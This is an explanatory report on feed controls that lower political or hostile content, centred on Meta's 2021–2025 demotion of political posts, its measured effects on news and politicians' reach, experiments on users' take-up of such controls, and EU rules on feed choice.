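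Audits of Facebook's advertising rules suggest that a 5 percent false-alarm rate is plausible. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) found that Facebook wrongly blocked 4.2 percent of test ads during the 2018 midterm campaign. The researchers had chosen ads that the system might mistake for political ones, such as ads for Veterans Day and national parks. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) found that 55 percent of the American ads that Facebook detected as political were not political. Advertisers had to declare political ads themselves, so the ads left for Facebook to detect probably included many of the harder cases.

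Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a classifier to be more certain before it labels something political. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) raised its classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.97, which cut the share of non-political ads wrongly flagged from 8 percent to 1 percent. A stricter threshold also misses more political ads. Even at 0.97, the classifier wrongly flagged an ad from an ice-cream shop that had presented its products as election candidates.

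A slider can also work without a fixed cutoff between political and nonpolitical posts. If a classifier estimates the probability that each post is political, the feed can lower posts in proportion to that estimate, so a borderline post drops a little and a campaign speech drops a lot. One feed in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) replaced the most political 20 percent of posts each time a user loaded it. This also avoids a fixed cutoff, but it replaces a fifth of the feed even when hardly any of it is political.

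### Who bears the mistakes

When Meta stopped recommending political posts on Instagram and Threads in 2024, many objections came from people whose work or identity might count as a social topic. *Threads* (2024), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, collected several. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said that Facebook had labelled her climate page political in 2018, and that interaction with it fell sharply and then stopped. Facebook was also ranking news and pages lower in general that year, so the label may not have been the only cause. Ena Da, a content creator in Brooklyn, feared that the policy would treat her perspective as a Black woman as political. Parker Molloy, a transgender journalist, had a similar concern.

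Many of these cases would not count as errors in the arithmetic above. A transgender patient's post about being refused treatment concerns a social topic that affects a group of people, so a classifier that lowers it has applied Meta's definition correctly. Accuracy figures therefore leave out much of the harm a broad definition can do. Such a definition would probably affect nurses and refugees more than football fans, because they often can't describe their week without touching on a social topic.

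Authors may also have no way of knowing whether their posts have been restricted. The Markup reported that only professional accounts on Instagram could check whether the company had made their posts ineligible for recommendation. An optional slider would affect fewer readers than a default setting, but it would give authors no more say.

Meta's ban on political and social-issue advertising in the European Union began in October 2025. *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (CJR, 2025) reports that the automated system reacted to trigger words and rejected promotions for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame. La Croix, a large French newspaper, appealed and got some posts restored. At XXI, a magazine with a smaller owner, one flagged ad could paralyse the whole account. Advertising rules are stricter than feed ranking, so these cases are better evidence of which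 subjects the software misclassifies than of how often it would lower ordinary posts.

Political content gets past a classifier more easily when people design it to. *The Houdini Ads*, from the European Digital Media Observatory, describes a cartoon that a pro-government group ran as an ad in Hungary. In it, a fox warns animals along the river Tisza that the opposition will bring in a property tax. Hungarians would recognize the reference to the opposition party TISZA, but Meta's system let the ad through. A topic control could therefore lower a patient's complaint about waiting lists in the feed more reliably than it lowers professional propaganda.

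Plain-language requests could reduce the dispute over what counts as political by letting users supply the definition. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users keep an editable log of their requests and turn each one up or down. A user could ask for less about elections but keep climate science. If she writes only "less politics", however, the model still has to infer which posts count as political.

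### Whether hostility is easier to classify

The evidence doesn't clearly show that hostility is easier to identify than political content, even though it shows in the wording of a post. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used a hostility measure that had matched expert judgements of comments 74 percent of the time. The measure scores language by its closeness to the word "hate", and the related terms include "racist" and "intolerance", so a post complaining about racism could score as hostile. The paper's toxicity score comes from a model trained on the fraction of raters who considered a comment toxic, so the scale itself reflects human disagreement.

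Someone also has to choose the threshold for toxicity. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) kept the most toxic tenth of comments, a cut-off that would select a tenth of even a very polite discussion. When a language model and human coders then identified whom the comments attacked, their agreement reached 0.72 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. That is respectable, but a control meant to reduce attacks on the other side has to identify who is being attacked as well as whether a comment is toxic.

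A hostility control can also affect political camps differently. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxic content in 21.4 percent of right-leaning posts, 18.9 percent of left-leaning posts and 4.0 percent of neutral ones. A filter based on those labels would demote a slightly larger share of right-leaning posts than left-leaning ones, and people would probably accuse it of bias even if every label were correct. It would also demote partisan posts about five times as often as neutral ones, so it would reduce some political content even though it targets only hostility.

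The better argument for classifying hostility is that people can remove it from their posts. Someone whose post is ranked lower because of an insult can make the same point without the insult, but someone whose illness or job counts as a social topic has no equivalent remedy. In 2024, Meta said that accounts it had blocked from recommendations could ask for a review or, as CJR reported, "stop posting this kind of content for a period of time".

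## What happened when Meta reduced political content for everyone?

Meta reduced political content by default from 2021 to early 2025, first on Facebook and later on Instagram and Threads. This was the largest real-world test of a topic control, but Meta published few of its measurements. Most of the evidence comes from leaked documents, Meta's announcements and outside researchers who tracked the reach of posts.

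### The first trials on Facebook

On an earnings call in January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that users didn't want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience, according to Social Media Today. His phrase covered both a subject (politics) and a tone (fighting), and Meta chose to act on the subject.

In February 2021, Facebook temporarily reduced political content for a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and a week later in the United States. It exempted posts from official government agencies and COVID-19 information from health authorities. Stepanov and Gupta describe these trials in *Political Content in Feeds*, a log that Meta updated until May 2025.

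That August, Meta called the results positive and extended the trials to Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland. It also began to rank political posts with less weight on the chance that a user would comment on or share them, and more weight on the chance that the user would give negative feedback. More countries followed in October, and on July 19, 2022, Meta announced that it had applied the change worldwide.

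Meta warned publishers that they might lose traffic. Some had lost as much as 30 percent after an earlier change, according to CJR's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021). In TheWrap's *As Facebook Limits Political Content, News Publishers Brace for Less Vitriol*, the co-owner of a small Iowa newspaper chain worried about traffic but welcomed the lower toxicity on his Facebook channel.

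Meta published only weak evidence that users benefited. In May 2022 it reported that people in the trials said they saw less content they did not find valuable, but it gave no figures. The same people could also have seen fewer posts they did value.

### Two ways to lower a political post

Meta publicly described the ranking change as putting less emphasis on comments and shares, but internally it wrote, "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" for predicted comments or shares, according to a company document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is*.

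Meta's reduction of political content undid part of Facebook's 2018 ranking update for political posts. That update had given more weight to comments, shares and reactions. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that after the update, engagement with news rose, the news that liberals and conservatives read overlapped less, and the quality of the information fell. The timing of these changes fits the update, but the data could not establish that the new weights caused them.

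Removing these signals has a different effect from lowering every political post's score by the same proportion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feed scores posts by adding the chance of a like to five times the chance of a comment. An angry political post has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 6 percent chance of a comment. For a calm political post the chances are 8 and 1 percent, and for a recipe they are 10 and 1 percent.

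| Post | All signals count | No comment signal for politics | Political scores cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.068 |
| Calm political post | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| Recipe | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both methods push the political posts below the recipe. A proportional cut keeps the angry post above the calm one, but removing the comment signal puts the calm post ahead, because most of the angry post's score came from the arguments it would start. Meta's worldwide change was therefore a topic control in how it selected posts, but it probably also worked a little like a hostility control within politics.

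### The harsher test in the United States and Canada

In January 2023, the Wall Street Journal revealed from internal documents that Meta had also tried a much blunter measure, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics on Facebook as much as possible. Zuckerberg and the board chose it in late 2021 as the most drastic of several options, according to the passages that Techdirt quotes. Meta tested it in the United States and Canada and planned to extend it in the summer of 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*.

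The results were poor on almost every measure in the documents. Users disliked the change, and their complaints about misinformation rose. Donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Neither Techdirt nor the Examiner reports how large these effects were. The fall in donations is also hard to interpret without knowing whether Meta compared users inside and outside the test or compared one period with another.

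Usage also fell, although Techdirt links the drop to the removal of the comment and share signals and reports that Meta considered it acceptable. Social Media Today reports only that engagement did not increase. In either case, the calmer feed did not have the hoped-for effect of bringing people back to Facebook.

CNN, Fox News and other traditional outlets lost 40 to 60 percent of their engagement, while less trustworthy outlets gained, according to the Washington Examiner. The Journal, as quoted by Techdirt, reported that views of what Facebook deemed "high quality news publishers" fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, so both may have fallen. In either case, the news remaining in the feed became less trustworthy on average. Techdirt's explanation is that established outlets do much of the reporting on sensitive topics, so a filter aimed at those topics affects them most.

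An internal presentation had warned that "the majority of users want the same amount or more civic content" and that the main bad experiences were divisiveness and misinformation within that content. This is more direct evidence than any of the public polls on whether people are tired of politics or of hostility, and it suggests hostility. A large minority could still want less political content, and a slider is meant for them. If the majority were 55 percent, for example, that minority would be 45 percent.

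The share of American users who thought Facebook had a bad effect on politics stayed at around 60 percent throughout. This was a failure for Meta, which wanted to escape that reputation. But the figure is a weak measure of whether the feed improved, because the question was about Facebook's effect on the country, and people judge that from the news and other people's behaviour as well as from their own feeds. A user whose feed quietly became less political had little reason to change their opinion.

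An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended it by the end of June 2022. The worldwide announcement in July was therefore a retreat to the milder method. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever defended the outcome in The Washington Times (2023), saying the company had tested various approaches and settled on one that reduced politics while giving people what they wanted.

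By then, politics made up less than 3 percent of what users saw in their feeds, according to Meta, down from 6 percent around the 2020 election. For someone who sees 200 posts a day, that means about 6 political posts instead of 12. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because feeds contain more politics in an election year.

### Instagram and Threads stop recommending politics

In February 2024, Instagram announced that it and Threads, both owned by Meta, would stop recommending political posts from accounts that users did not follow, unless users turned those recommendations on. Posts from accounts they did follow would appear as before.

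The change reached users in March, with little warning and in a year of major elections, according to WHYY's *Meta is limiting how much political content users see*. In June, after an app update, users noticed that their settings had changed to limit political content. Meta said this was an error, Combs reports in *How Meta's content moderation changes will put more politics in your feed*. Until Meta fixed it, anyone who had asked for political recommendations could have lost them without knowing.

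Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for changes to social media, tried to measure the effect in *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes 65% Drop in Reach for Prominent Accounts* (2024). It used figures from March 8 to May 24 for five Instagram accounts, including those of Hillary Clinton and the LGBTQ group GLAAD. The accounts had 13.5 million followers in total. Their average weekly reach per post fell by an estimated 65 percent over ten weeks, according to Clanton (2024), in *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content*.

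The figures are good evidence that these five accounts lost reach, but poor evidence of the cause. Accountable Tech dated the start of the rollout to the week of March 18, according to Tech Policy Press' *Report Finds Meta’s Approach to Political Content Reduces Reach for Activist Accounts*. The "before" period begins on International Women's Day, so it lasts only about ten days. One of the five accounts is called Feminist, and its posts may well have reached more people than usual that week. If the rollout began in early March, as Clanton says, there may be no "before" period at all.

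A control group of large cooking or sports accounts would have helped show whether the policy caused the decline. If those accounts had kept their reach over the same ten weeks, a seasonal dip or a general change to Instagram would have been a much less likely explanation. A breakdown by audience would also have helped, because the policy covered only recommendations to people who didn't follow an account. A fall confined to non-followers would have pointed strongly to the policy. Meta told Bloomberg that other factors might explain the decline and that reach often rises and falls.

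Five accounts also can't show how much the policy affected political accounts in general. Accountable Tech looked for participants across the political spectrum, but only left-leaning accounts volunteered, and those that had already noticed a decline had the most reason to take part. The 65 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the policy hurt the left more than the right.

### The return to a standard setting

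On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that Instagram and Threads would recommend political posts again. Users could choose between less, standard and more political content, with standard as the default. According to Combs, Zuckerberg said that people had once asked for less politics "because it was making people stressed" but that Meta was now hearing that they wanted it back.

The default for Facebook's political content setting changed even though the control looked the same. When the setting arrived in September 2024, Stepanov and Gupta explained that moving away from the default might increase political content. By May 2025, they described the same setting as a way to see less. A user who never touched it went from a feed with reduced political content to an ordinary one.

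The policy has stayed broadly where the reversal left it, and Meta offers political-content controls on all three apps.

In October 2026, Facebook also began rolling out follow-up questions about what people disliked when they used its "Not interested" button, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Users can now say whether the subject or the tone was the problem, which Facebook's political setting never allowed.

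### How far news and politicians' posts travelled

Two independent studies followed posts on Facebook through the reduction and its reversal. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025. For comparison, they used posts by 21 large non-news pages, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL.

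Reactions to news posts fell by about 78 percent between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to non-news posts rose. The news organizations did not cut back on posting, and Zaman and colleagues estimate that the supply of political posts from followed pages and groups fell by only about half a percent after the 2021 change. Before 2021, reactions to news and non-news posts had moved roughly in proportion, which strengthens the case that ranking caused the later gap.

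Average reactions per news post fell most clearly in spring 2022, from about 1,793 to 1,185, and in summer 2023, from 845 to 520. The first drop came shortly before Meta's worldwide rollout and overlapped with the harsher test, but reactions kept falling after that test ended, so the test can't explain the whole decline. The second drop followed Meta's decision to stop showing several political posts in a row, but it also happened around the time of the company's ban on news in Canada, which was separate from down-ranking.

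The 78 percent figure probably overstates the policy's effect somewhat, because it is measured from a high starting point. Reactions averaged about 2,397 per post between April 2020 and March 2021, which included a pandemic, a presidential election and the attack on the Capitol. The average in the period before that was about 1,551. Measured from there, the fall to 520 is about two-thirds, which is still very large.

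Talaga and colleagues also found that low-quality outlets lost the most, which seems to contradict the Journal's documents. Reactions to outlets of low, medium and high quality all fell to similar levels. However, Talaga and colleagues counted reactions over several years, while the Journal's documents covered views during a test of a few months. The two results may also reflect different ranking methods. Removing the reward for comments and shares should hurt outlets that rely on provocation, while demoting sensitive subjects should hurt outlets that cover a lot of serious news. If so, the choice of method determines whether reducing political content leaves users with better or worse news, though nobody has tested this directly.

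After Meta reversed the policy, average reactions per news post nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193, and only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Some of the rise may reflect interest in the news itself, because Donald Trump returned to office during the five weeks between Meta's announcement and the end of the data.

Reactions are only an indirect measure of what people saw. In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) used view counts for 2.5 million posts by Italian politicians and by pages that he classes as extremist, many of which were hostile to vaccines and the mainstream media. He looked for sudden changes in the data rather than assuming that Meta's announced dates applied to Italy. Views fell in September 2021, ten months before the worldwide announcement, fell again in January 2023, and began to recover in March 2025.

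| Group | Views per post, Jan–Sept 2021 | Views per post, Jan 2023–Mar 2025 | Views per post, after Mar 2025 | Total weekly views, first to second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members of parliament | 53,368 | 14,869 | 34,918 | 127.5m to 25.1m |
| Prominent politicians outside parliament | 84,670 | 36,153 | 58,187 | 167.3m to 42.2m |
| Extremist pages | 12,529 | 9,484 | 9,218 | 43.4m to 49.3m |

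The re-elected members lost 72 percent of their views per post and later recovered to only 65 percent of the original level. The extremist pages lost much less per post and increased their posting by about 60 percent, so their total audience grew. By the second period they had more weekly views than either group of politicians, although they had started far behind.

This is the most worrying result about the policy because it suggests that reducing political content by default can change who dominates the politics that remains. Giglietto cautions that the extremist pages may have posted more for unrelated reasons, that Meta's view counts combine paid and unpaid views, and that the drop in January 2023 could partly be a lull after Italy's election. He also had no non-political pages for comparison. The recovery after the reversal makes it likely that ranking reduced the politicians' views,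 but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

### Meta's reasons and the objections

Meta's official explanation, which changed little over time, was that it was giving users what they asked for. Instagram's Adam Mosseri was more candid about the company's own interests, writing in 2023 that any extra engagement or revenue from politics was "not worth all the scrutiny, negativity (let's be honest), or the integrity risks". Experts cited by WHYY also thought Meta wanted to distance itself from accusations of political bias and from blame for misinformation.

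He also argued from principle, telling Bloomberg in 2024 that Instagram shouldn't show people "a hot take on a political issue" from an account they had not chosen to follow, as Clanton reports. That is reasonable, but it applies equally to opinions on other subjects, such as football. Meta limited only political recommendations, so the principle can't have been the whole reason.

Critics objected most to the loss of incidental exposure. Tama Leaver, who studies the internet, argued in The Conversation that many young Australians come across news on Instagram without looking for it, and that they would miss political stories that might have moved them to think or act. He also expected creators to avoid politics, because a political post could lose them the recommendations they depend on. Some conservatives also objected. According to Tech Policy Press, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn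 asked why Meta was suppressing political content months before a presidential election.

Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, defended part of the policy in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025). He considered it real progress that Meta had removed incentives for comments and shares on sensitive topics, because this reduces the reward for provocation without anyone having to judge what people may say. When Meta announced the reversal, he worried that it would restore those incentives, and he noted that the company had not made clear what it was changing.

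The objection about secrecy is the hardest for Meta to answer. Giglietto notes that Meta's post-election reports to European institutions do not mention the policy, although elected representatives may have lost most of their audience because of it. Meta's claims about demand are also difficult to check. It cited users who wanted less politics when it introduced the policy, and users who wanted politics back when it reversed it. Yet Meta had already found in internal research that most users wanted at least as much political content as they were getting.

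### Why a default is weak evidence about a choice

It would be easy to conclude from the harsher test that people don't like feeds with less politics. But the test averaged together people who wanted the change and people who didn't. Let *s* be the share of users who would be happier with less politics, *g* their average gain, and *h* the average loss to everyone else. Then

*average effect of the default = sg − (1 − s)h*

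A slider affects only the people who use it. If a share *u* of those who would gain turn it down, and nobody else does, then

*average effect of the slider = usg*

Suppose that 40 percent of users would gain one point of satisfaction from seeing less political content and the other 60 percent would lose one. Reducing it for everyone by default would lower average satisfaction by 0.2 points. A slider that only a quarter of the first group finds would raise it by 0.1, even though it makes the same change to their feeds. This comparison assumes that people know what they will like, and it covers only satisfaction, so it leaves out anything they fail to learn.

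The same reasoning limits what can be learned from the Instagram policy. Most of the people under it had not asked for less politics, and many would not have known about the setting. When a company changes people's feeds without asking, any anger is partly about having no say, a problem that a voluntary slider would avoid.

Meta's tests are more informative about what a topic control does to a feed than about whether the people who choose one will be satisfied. If software that demotes sensitive topics cuts CNN's posts more than those of less trusted outlets, it will also do so for people who chose the setting. They may be pleased with their quieter feeds even as the news left in them gets worse.

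The effects on publishers and politicians depend on how many people see less political content. When a platform reduces it for everyone by default, a newspaper can lose most of its Facebook audience within a year or two, and pages have a reason to post more often or avoid politics. One reader using a slider to see less politics has none of these effects, but if tens of millions did so, publishers would face much the same losses as under a default, and readers who had left their sliders alone could have less political reporting to read.

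## What do people do when they are offered the control?

A voluntary control helps only the people who accept it and leave it on. When researchers offered people a filtered feed, the number who accepted depended heavily on which option was preselected, and few people changed their choice later. The offer can also change how people judge their feed, even when the feed itself stays the same.

### An offer that left the posts unchanged

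In the most direct test, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026, *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*) asked people to evaluate posts from a fictional platform. Half of them could first choose to filter out toxic political content. Everyone then judged the same posts, whatever they had chosen. The filter was a hostility control, since it was described as removing toxic political posts while keeping other political posts.

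People who were offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform than people who were not. Both groups saw the same posts, so the offer itself must have raised satisfaction. But those who chose the filter rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who were never offered it.

The two results are compatible because satisfaction concerned the platform and hostility concerned the posts. A user who is offered a control may think better of the platform and still examine its posts more closely. The first result is a warning for any company that judges its controls by satisfaction surveys, because a control that does nothing could still score well.

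In a follow-up experiment, people who saw only positive posts gave higher hostility ratings than people who saw both positive and negative posts. So even a filter that worked perfectly might not make a feed seem less hostile.

### Why the same posts seemed more hostile

Alqabandi and colleagues argue that the choice raises expectations. Someone who has asked for a feed without toxic politics judges it by a stricter standard, so a sarcastic remark they would once have ignored now looks like a failure of the filter. The researchers also suggest that some people rate posts harshly to "train" the algorithm. In the first explanation, people notice more hostility, while in the second they notice the same amount but report more of it. Telling participants that their ratings will never affect a feed would help to separate the two.

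The first experiment's result has other possible explanations. An offer to remove toxic political content may make people look for toxicity simply by mentioning it. If so, a notice about toxic posts that didn't offer a filter would have the same effect. The people who chose the filter may also have been more sensitive to hostility than the comparison group, in ways the comparison did not account for. Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not would remove that problem, but including the people who declined the filter would make the measured effect smaller.

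A third possibility is that people who asked for the filter were disappointed. They saw the same posts as everyone else, so any toxic post was evidence that the filter had failed. This reaction should be weaker on a real platform with a working filter.

The follow-up makes disappointment less convincing as a full explanation, since people who saw nothing negative also gave higher hostility ratings. But the follow-up result could also reflect a contrast effect, which doesn't depend on expectations. People judge things partly by comparison with what they have just seen, and a mildly barbed post stands out more among friendly posts than among insults. This effect can't explain the first experiment, because both groups saw the same posts.

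Raised expectations could therefore explain both results, which counts in favour of that explanation, but the results could also have two separate causes. Either way, people may get used to a cleaner feed and start objecting to posts they used to tolerate, so hostility ratings are a poor measure of how much hostility a filter has removed. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, because someone who set a filter six months ago may have forgotten about it, and their expectations may have settled.

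### How the starting option changes the choice

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, tested how the design of a control affects its use. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes their trial with 3,500 British adults in late 2023. Participants signed up to WeConnect, a simulated platform, chose between "All content types" and "Reduced sensitive content", and then browsed 24 posts. Hate, violence or misinformation appeared in 12 of the posts for those who chose all content types and in two for those who chose the reduced setting.

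The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the sign-up page. The basic version had nothing selected in advance and put examples of sensitive content behind a "Learn more" link. Another had "All content types" selected in advance, and a third displayed the examples on the page. The last two presented the examples in a short tutorial, which people could skip in only one version.

The starting option made a large difference. The Behavioural Insights Team later ran a small separate experiment with the reduced setting selected in advance, which completes the comparison:

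| Sign-up page | Share choosing reduced sensitive content |
|---|---|
| "All content types" selected in advance | 15% |
| Nothing selected in advance | 24% |
| Nothing selected in advance, examples on the page | 29% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" selected in advance | 42% |

These figures give a rough idea of how many people have a firm preference. If the groups were comparable and nobody rejected an option simply because it was the default, then 15 percent wanted the reduced setting enough to override the opposite default, and 58 percent wanted all content that much. The remaining 27 percent kept whichever option was already selected. When nothing was selected and they had to decide, about a third of that group chose the reduced setting.

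This makes it hard to distinguish users' choices from the effect of a company's default. A platform could truthfully report that 42 percent of its users had "chosen" a filtered feed, even though only 15 percent would have sought one out. But most people chose to see all content under every version, so the default didn't determine the majority's choice.

Explaining the choice mattered less than the default, and people made little effort to learn about the control. Only five of the roughly 700 people in the basic group clicked "Learn more", and 73 percent of those who could skip the tutorial did so. Putting the examples on the page raised the share choosing the reduced setting by five percentage points. The examples did not make people better at telling sensitive posts from other posts afterwards, so they probably worked by drawing attention to the issue. An explanation could teach people more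 about a politics slider, because most people recognize a violent post but few would guess that "less politics" may also reduce posts about vaccines or school closures.

### Why so few people changed their minds

After the last post, Shakhina and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to keep or change their setting. Either choice took one click. Of the 3,500 participants, 3,069 kept their setting, 320 switched to the reduced setting, and 111 switched to all content. About 24 percent had started with the reduced setting, so roughly one in eight people on each setting switched, and the share on the reduced setting rose to about 30 percent.

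The researchers had expected more switching among people for whom "All content types" was preselected, because some of them would have ended up with a feed they didn't want. They found no significant difference in switching. This could mean that the default mainly influenced people who didn't care much either way, or that people tend to keep whatever setting they have. The effort of switching is an unlikely explanation, since it takes one click.

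The Behavioural Insights Team favours the explanation that participants had weak preferences, and says content controls may be a "blunt tool". Its researchers suspect that people would rather skip single posts or block an account than choose between two settings for the whole feed. This is plausible, and a continuous slider would partly solve that problem. But the trial's design also gave participants little reason to care about the setting. They were asked about it at the end of the feed, when changing it could no longer improve what they read. They were also survey panel members on a platform they would never use again, whereas people who open the same app every evening have much more reason to get the setting right.

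Among people who switched to the reduced setting, 43 percent said they did so because they had seen content that upset them. Fewer people switched the other way, and 65 percent of them said they were curious to see what would change.

The two organizations also tested reminders in a second trial. Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) reports that 4 percent of participants checked their settings without a prompt, compared with 17 to 23 percent of those who received one. A message about how easy it was to change the settings worked better than one about taking control of the feed. Prompts also worked slightly better after people had engaged with sensitive content than before (21 against 18 percent). Presumably, fewer people changed their settings than checked them.

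### How many people use controls on real platforms

According to the Behavioural Insights Team, 26 percent of British social media users say they use content controls. The figure relies on users' memory. It also covers many kinds of controls, so the share using any particular one must be lower. A politics setting is also less familiar than a filter for violent or sexual material and usually sits several menus deep.

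Publicity can quickly make people aware of a setting. When Instagram began limiting political recommendations by default in March 2024, users soon noticed and many criticized the change (NPR, 2024). But complaints are a poor measure of how many people went on to change the setting.

Platforms have the records that would show what people do when offered these controls, and regulators have been trying to find out. In August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research on "how often users interact with options to better control their recommendations", including feeds that don't rely on profiling. Fabbri (2026) describes the invitation in *Ineffective by design* and ends by asking whether users given more control over their feeds will use it.

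Even good figures on how many people use the controls would not show what the controls do. Doctoral student Cameron Moy examined five platforms popular with American teenagers and found nine common types of control. He wrote that "there is little understanding" of how the platforms label content or how the tools change a feed, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*.

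MySky's politics dial would provide useful data because it has a numerical default, so any other value means the user changed it. The most informative figures would be the share of users who ever move the dial, the direction they move it and the share who later move it back. These figures would probably overstate demand for such a control on a large platform, since MySky's users are self-selected.

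### Why comparing users with non-users proves little

People who used the slider to reduce political content would have differed from those who didn't even before the slider was available. If a platform with such records found that the first group was happier, that alone would not show that the slider was the reason.

These differences can be large. In the WeConnect trial, the odds that a man chose the reduced setting were 0.42 times those of a comparable woman. For example, if 30 percent of women in a group chose it, about 15 percent of similar men would. People aged 55 and over were more likely to choose it than those in the middle age group. People without a degree and heavier users of social media were less likely to choose it. Each of these traits could also affect how satisfied someone is with a feed.

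Such differences can reverse the apparent effect. Suppose that people who dislike political posts rate their feed 5 out of 10 and everyone else rates it 6. The first group uses the slider to see less politics, and its rating rises to 5.5. Someone comparing the two groups would then conclude that the slider lowers satisfaction by half a point, although it raised satisfaction by half a point for everyone who used it.

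Researchers can adjust for age, sex and education, but a platform rarely knows how much politics upsets each user, and that difference probably matters most. Following the same people over time avoids comparing different kinds of people, but people often change a setting at a bad moment, as the reasons given in the WeConnect trial suggest. Someone who turns politics down after a miserable election night would probably have felt better a week later anyway, but in a before-and-after comparison her recovery would look like an effect of the slider.

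### What a randomized offer can measure

Researchers can randomly decide who is offered a setting, though they can't easily force people to choose it. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. The comparison has to include everyone who received the offer, even those who declined it, because those who accepted are a self-selected group.

If nobody can use the control without the offer, and the offer affects people only through the control, then

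*gain per accepter = (average with the offer − average without it) / share who accept*

Suppose that 20 percent of people accept a politics slider when offered one, and that average satisfaction is 0.04 SD higher in the group that received the offer than in the group that didn't. If we assume the offer doesn't affect people who decline it, the whole increase comes from the 20 percent who accepted, and their average gain is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2 SD.

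The weak point is the assumption that the offer has no effect by itself, and Alqabandi and colleagues found evidence against it. In their first experiment, the filter changed no posts, yet offering it raised satisfaction. Dividing that increase by the share of people who chose the filter would have made the filter itself appear beneficial.

A small effect of this kind can make a large difference to the estimate. If the offer raises everyone's satisfaction by *d*, researchers should subtract *d* before dividing:

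| Effect of the offer itself (*d*) | Increase left to explain | Implied gain per accepter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.04 SD | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 SD | −0.01 SD | −0.05 SD |

If the offer itself pleased people by only 0.04 SD, that would account for the entire result. Hostility ratings could be biased in the opposite direction. If choosing a filter makes people judge posts more harshly, a filter that removes many hostile posts could appear to have little effect.

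A better experiment would offer the filter to two groups, tell everyone that it might take some weeks to start working, and delay it for one group. The people who accept should be alike in both groups, since they responded to the same offer, but during the delay only one group would have a changed feed. Comparing those who accept in each group would show the effect of the filter, and adding a third group with no offer would show the effect of the offer. This design would work equally well for a topic control, where the offer could have a different effect because users are promised less politics rather than a politer feed.

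Low take-up creates a more practical problem, because it makes the average difference very small and hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase of 0.04 SD at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 9,800 people who get the offer and as many who don't. If only 4 percent accepted and each gained the same amount, the average would rise by 0.008 SD, and each group would need about 245,000 people. MySky has some 60,000 daily users, which is enough for the first experiment but not the second.

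Prompts can raise take-up, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But the estimate then applies to people who respond to a prompt, who may care less about the slider than those who would have found it on their own. That makes it useful to a platform considering reminders, but not for judging how much the slider helps its most determined users.

### Laws that require a choice of feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer users some choices about ranking. Article 27 requires them to explain how their recommender systems work. If they offer several ways to order a feed, they must also let users pick one and change it at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from the feed itself (Article 27(3)). Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling (using personal data to infer what someone is like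 or will want).

Neither article requires platforms to offer a politics slider, and a feed without profiling can still contain a lot of political content. Article 27(3) could arguably cover a politics setting that a platform already offers, because the setting changes the order of posts, but the leading case was about profiling.

In that case, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam. Users of Facebook and Instagram could switch to a feed without profiling, but the apps returned them to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved between sections. On October 2, 2025, the district court ordered Meta to preserve the user's choice and to make the option directly accessible. According to Fabbri, the court reasoned that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy.

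The Ofcom trials support that reasoning. Most people don't revisit a setting, so if it keeps resetting, most of them will end up with the option the company prefers. Someone who opens Instagram ten times a day would have had to change the setting back each time.

Meta appealed, but it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law and plans to contest that finding in separate proceedings. On March 10, 2026, the appeal court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days at €100,000 a day (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The court rejected a complaint that the small downward arrow leading to Instagram's other feeds was too obscure, because it thought users could understand a common menu symbol. They probably can, but almost none of the WeConnect participants clicked "Learn more",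 although they presumably understood it.

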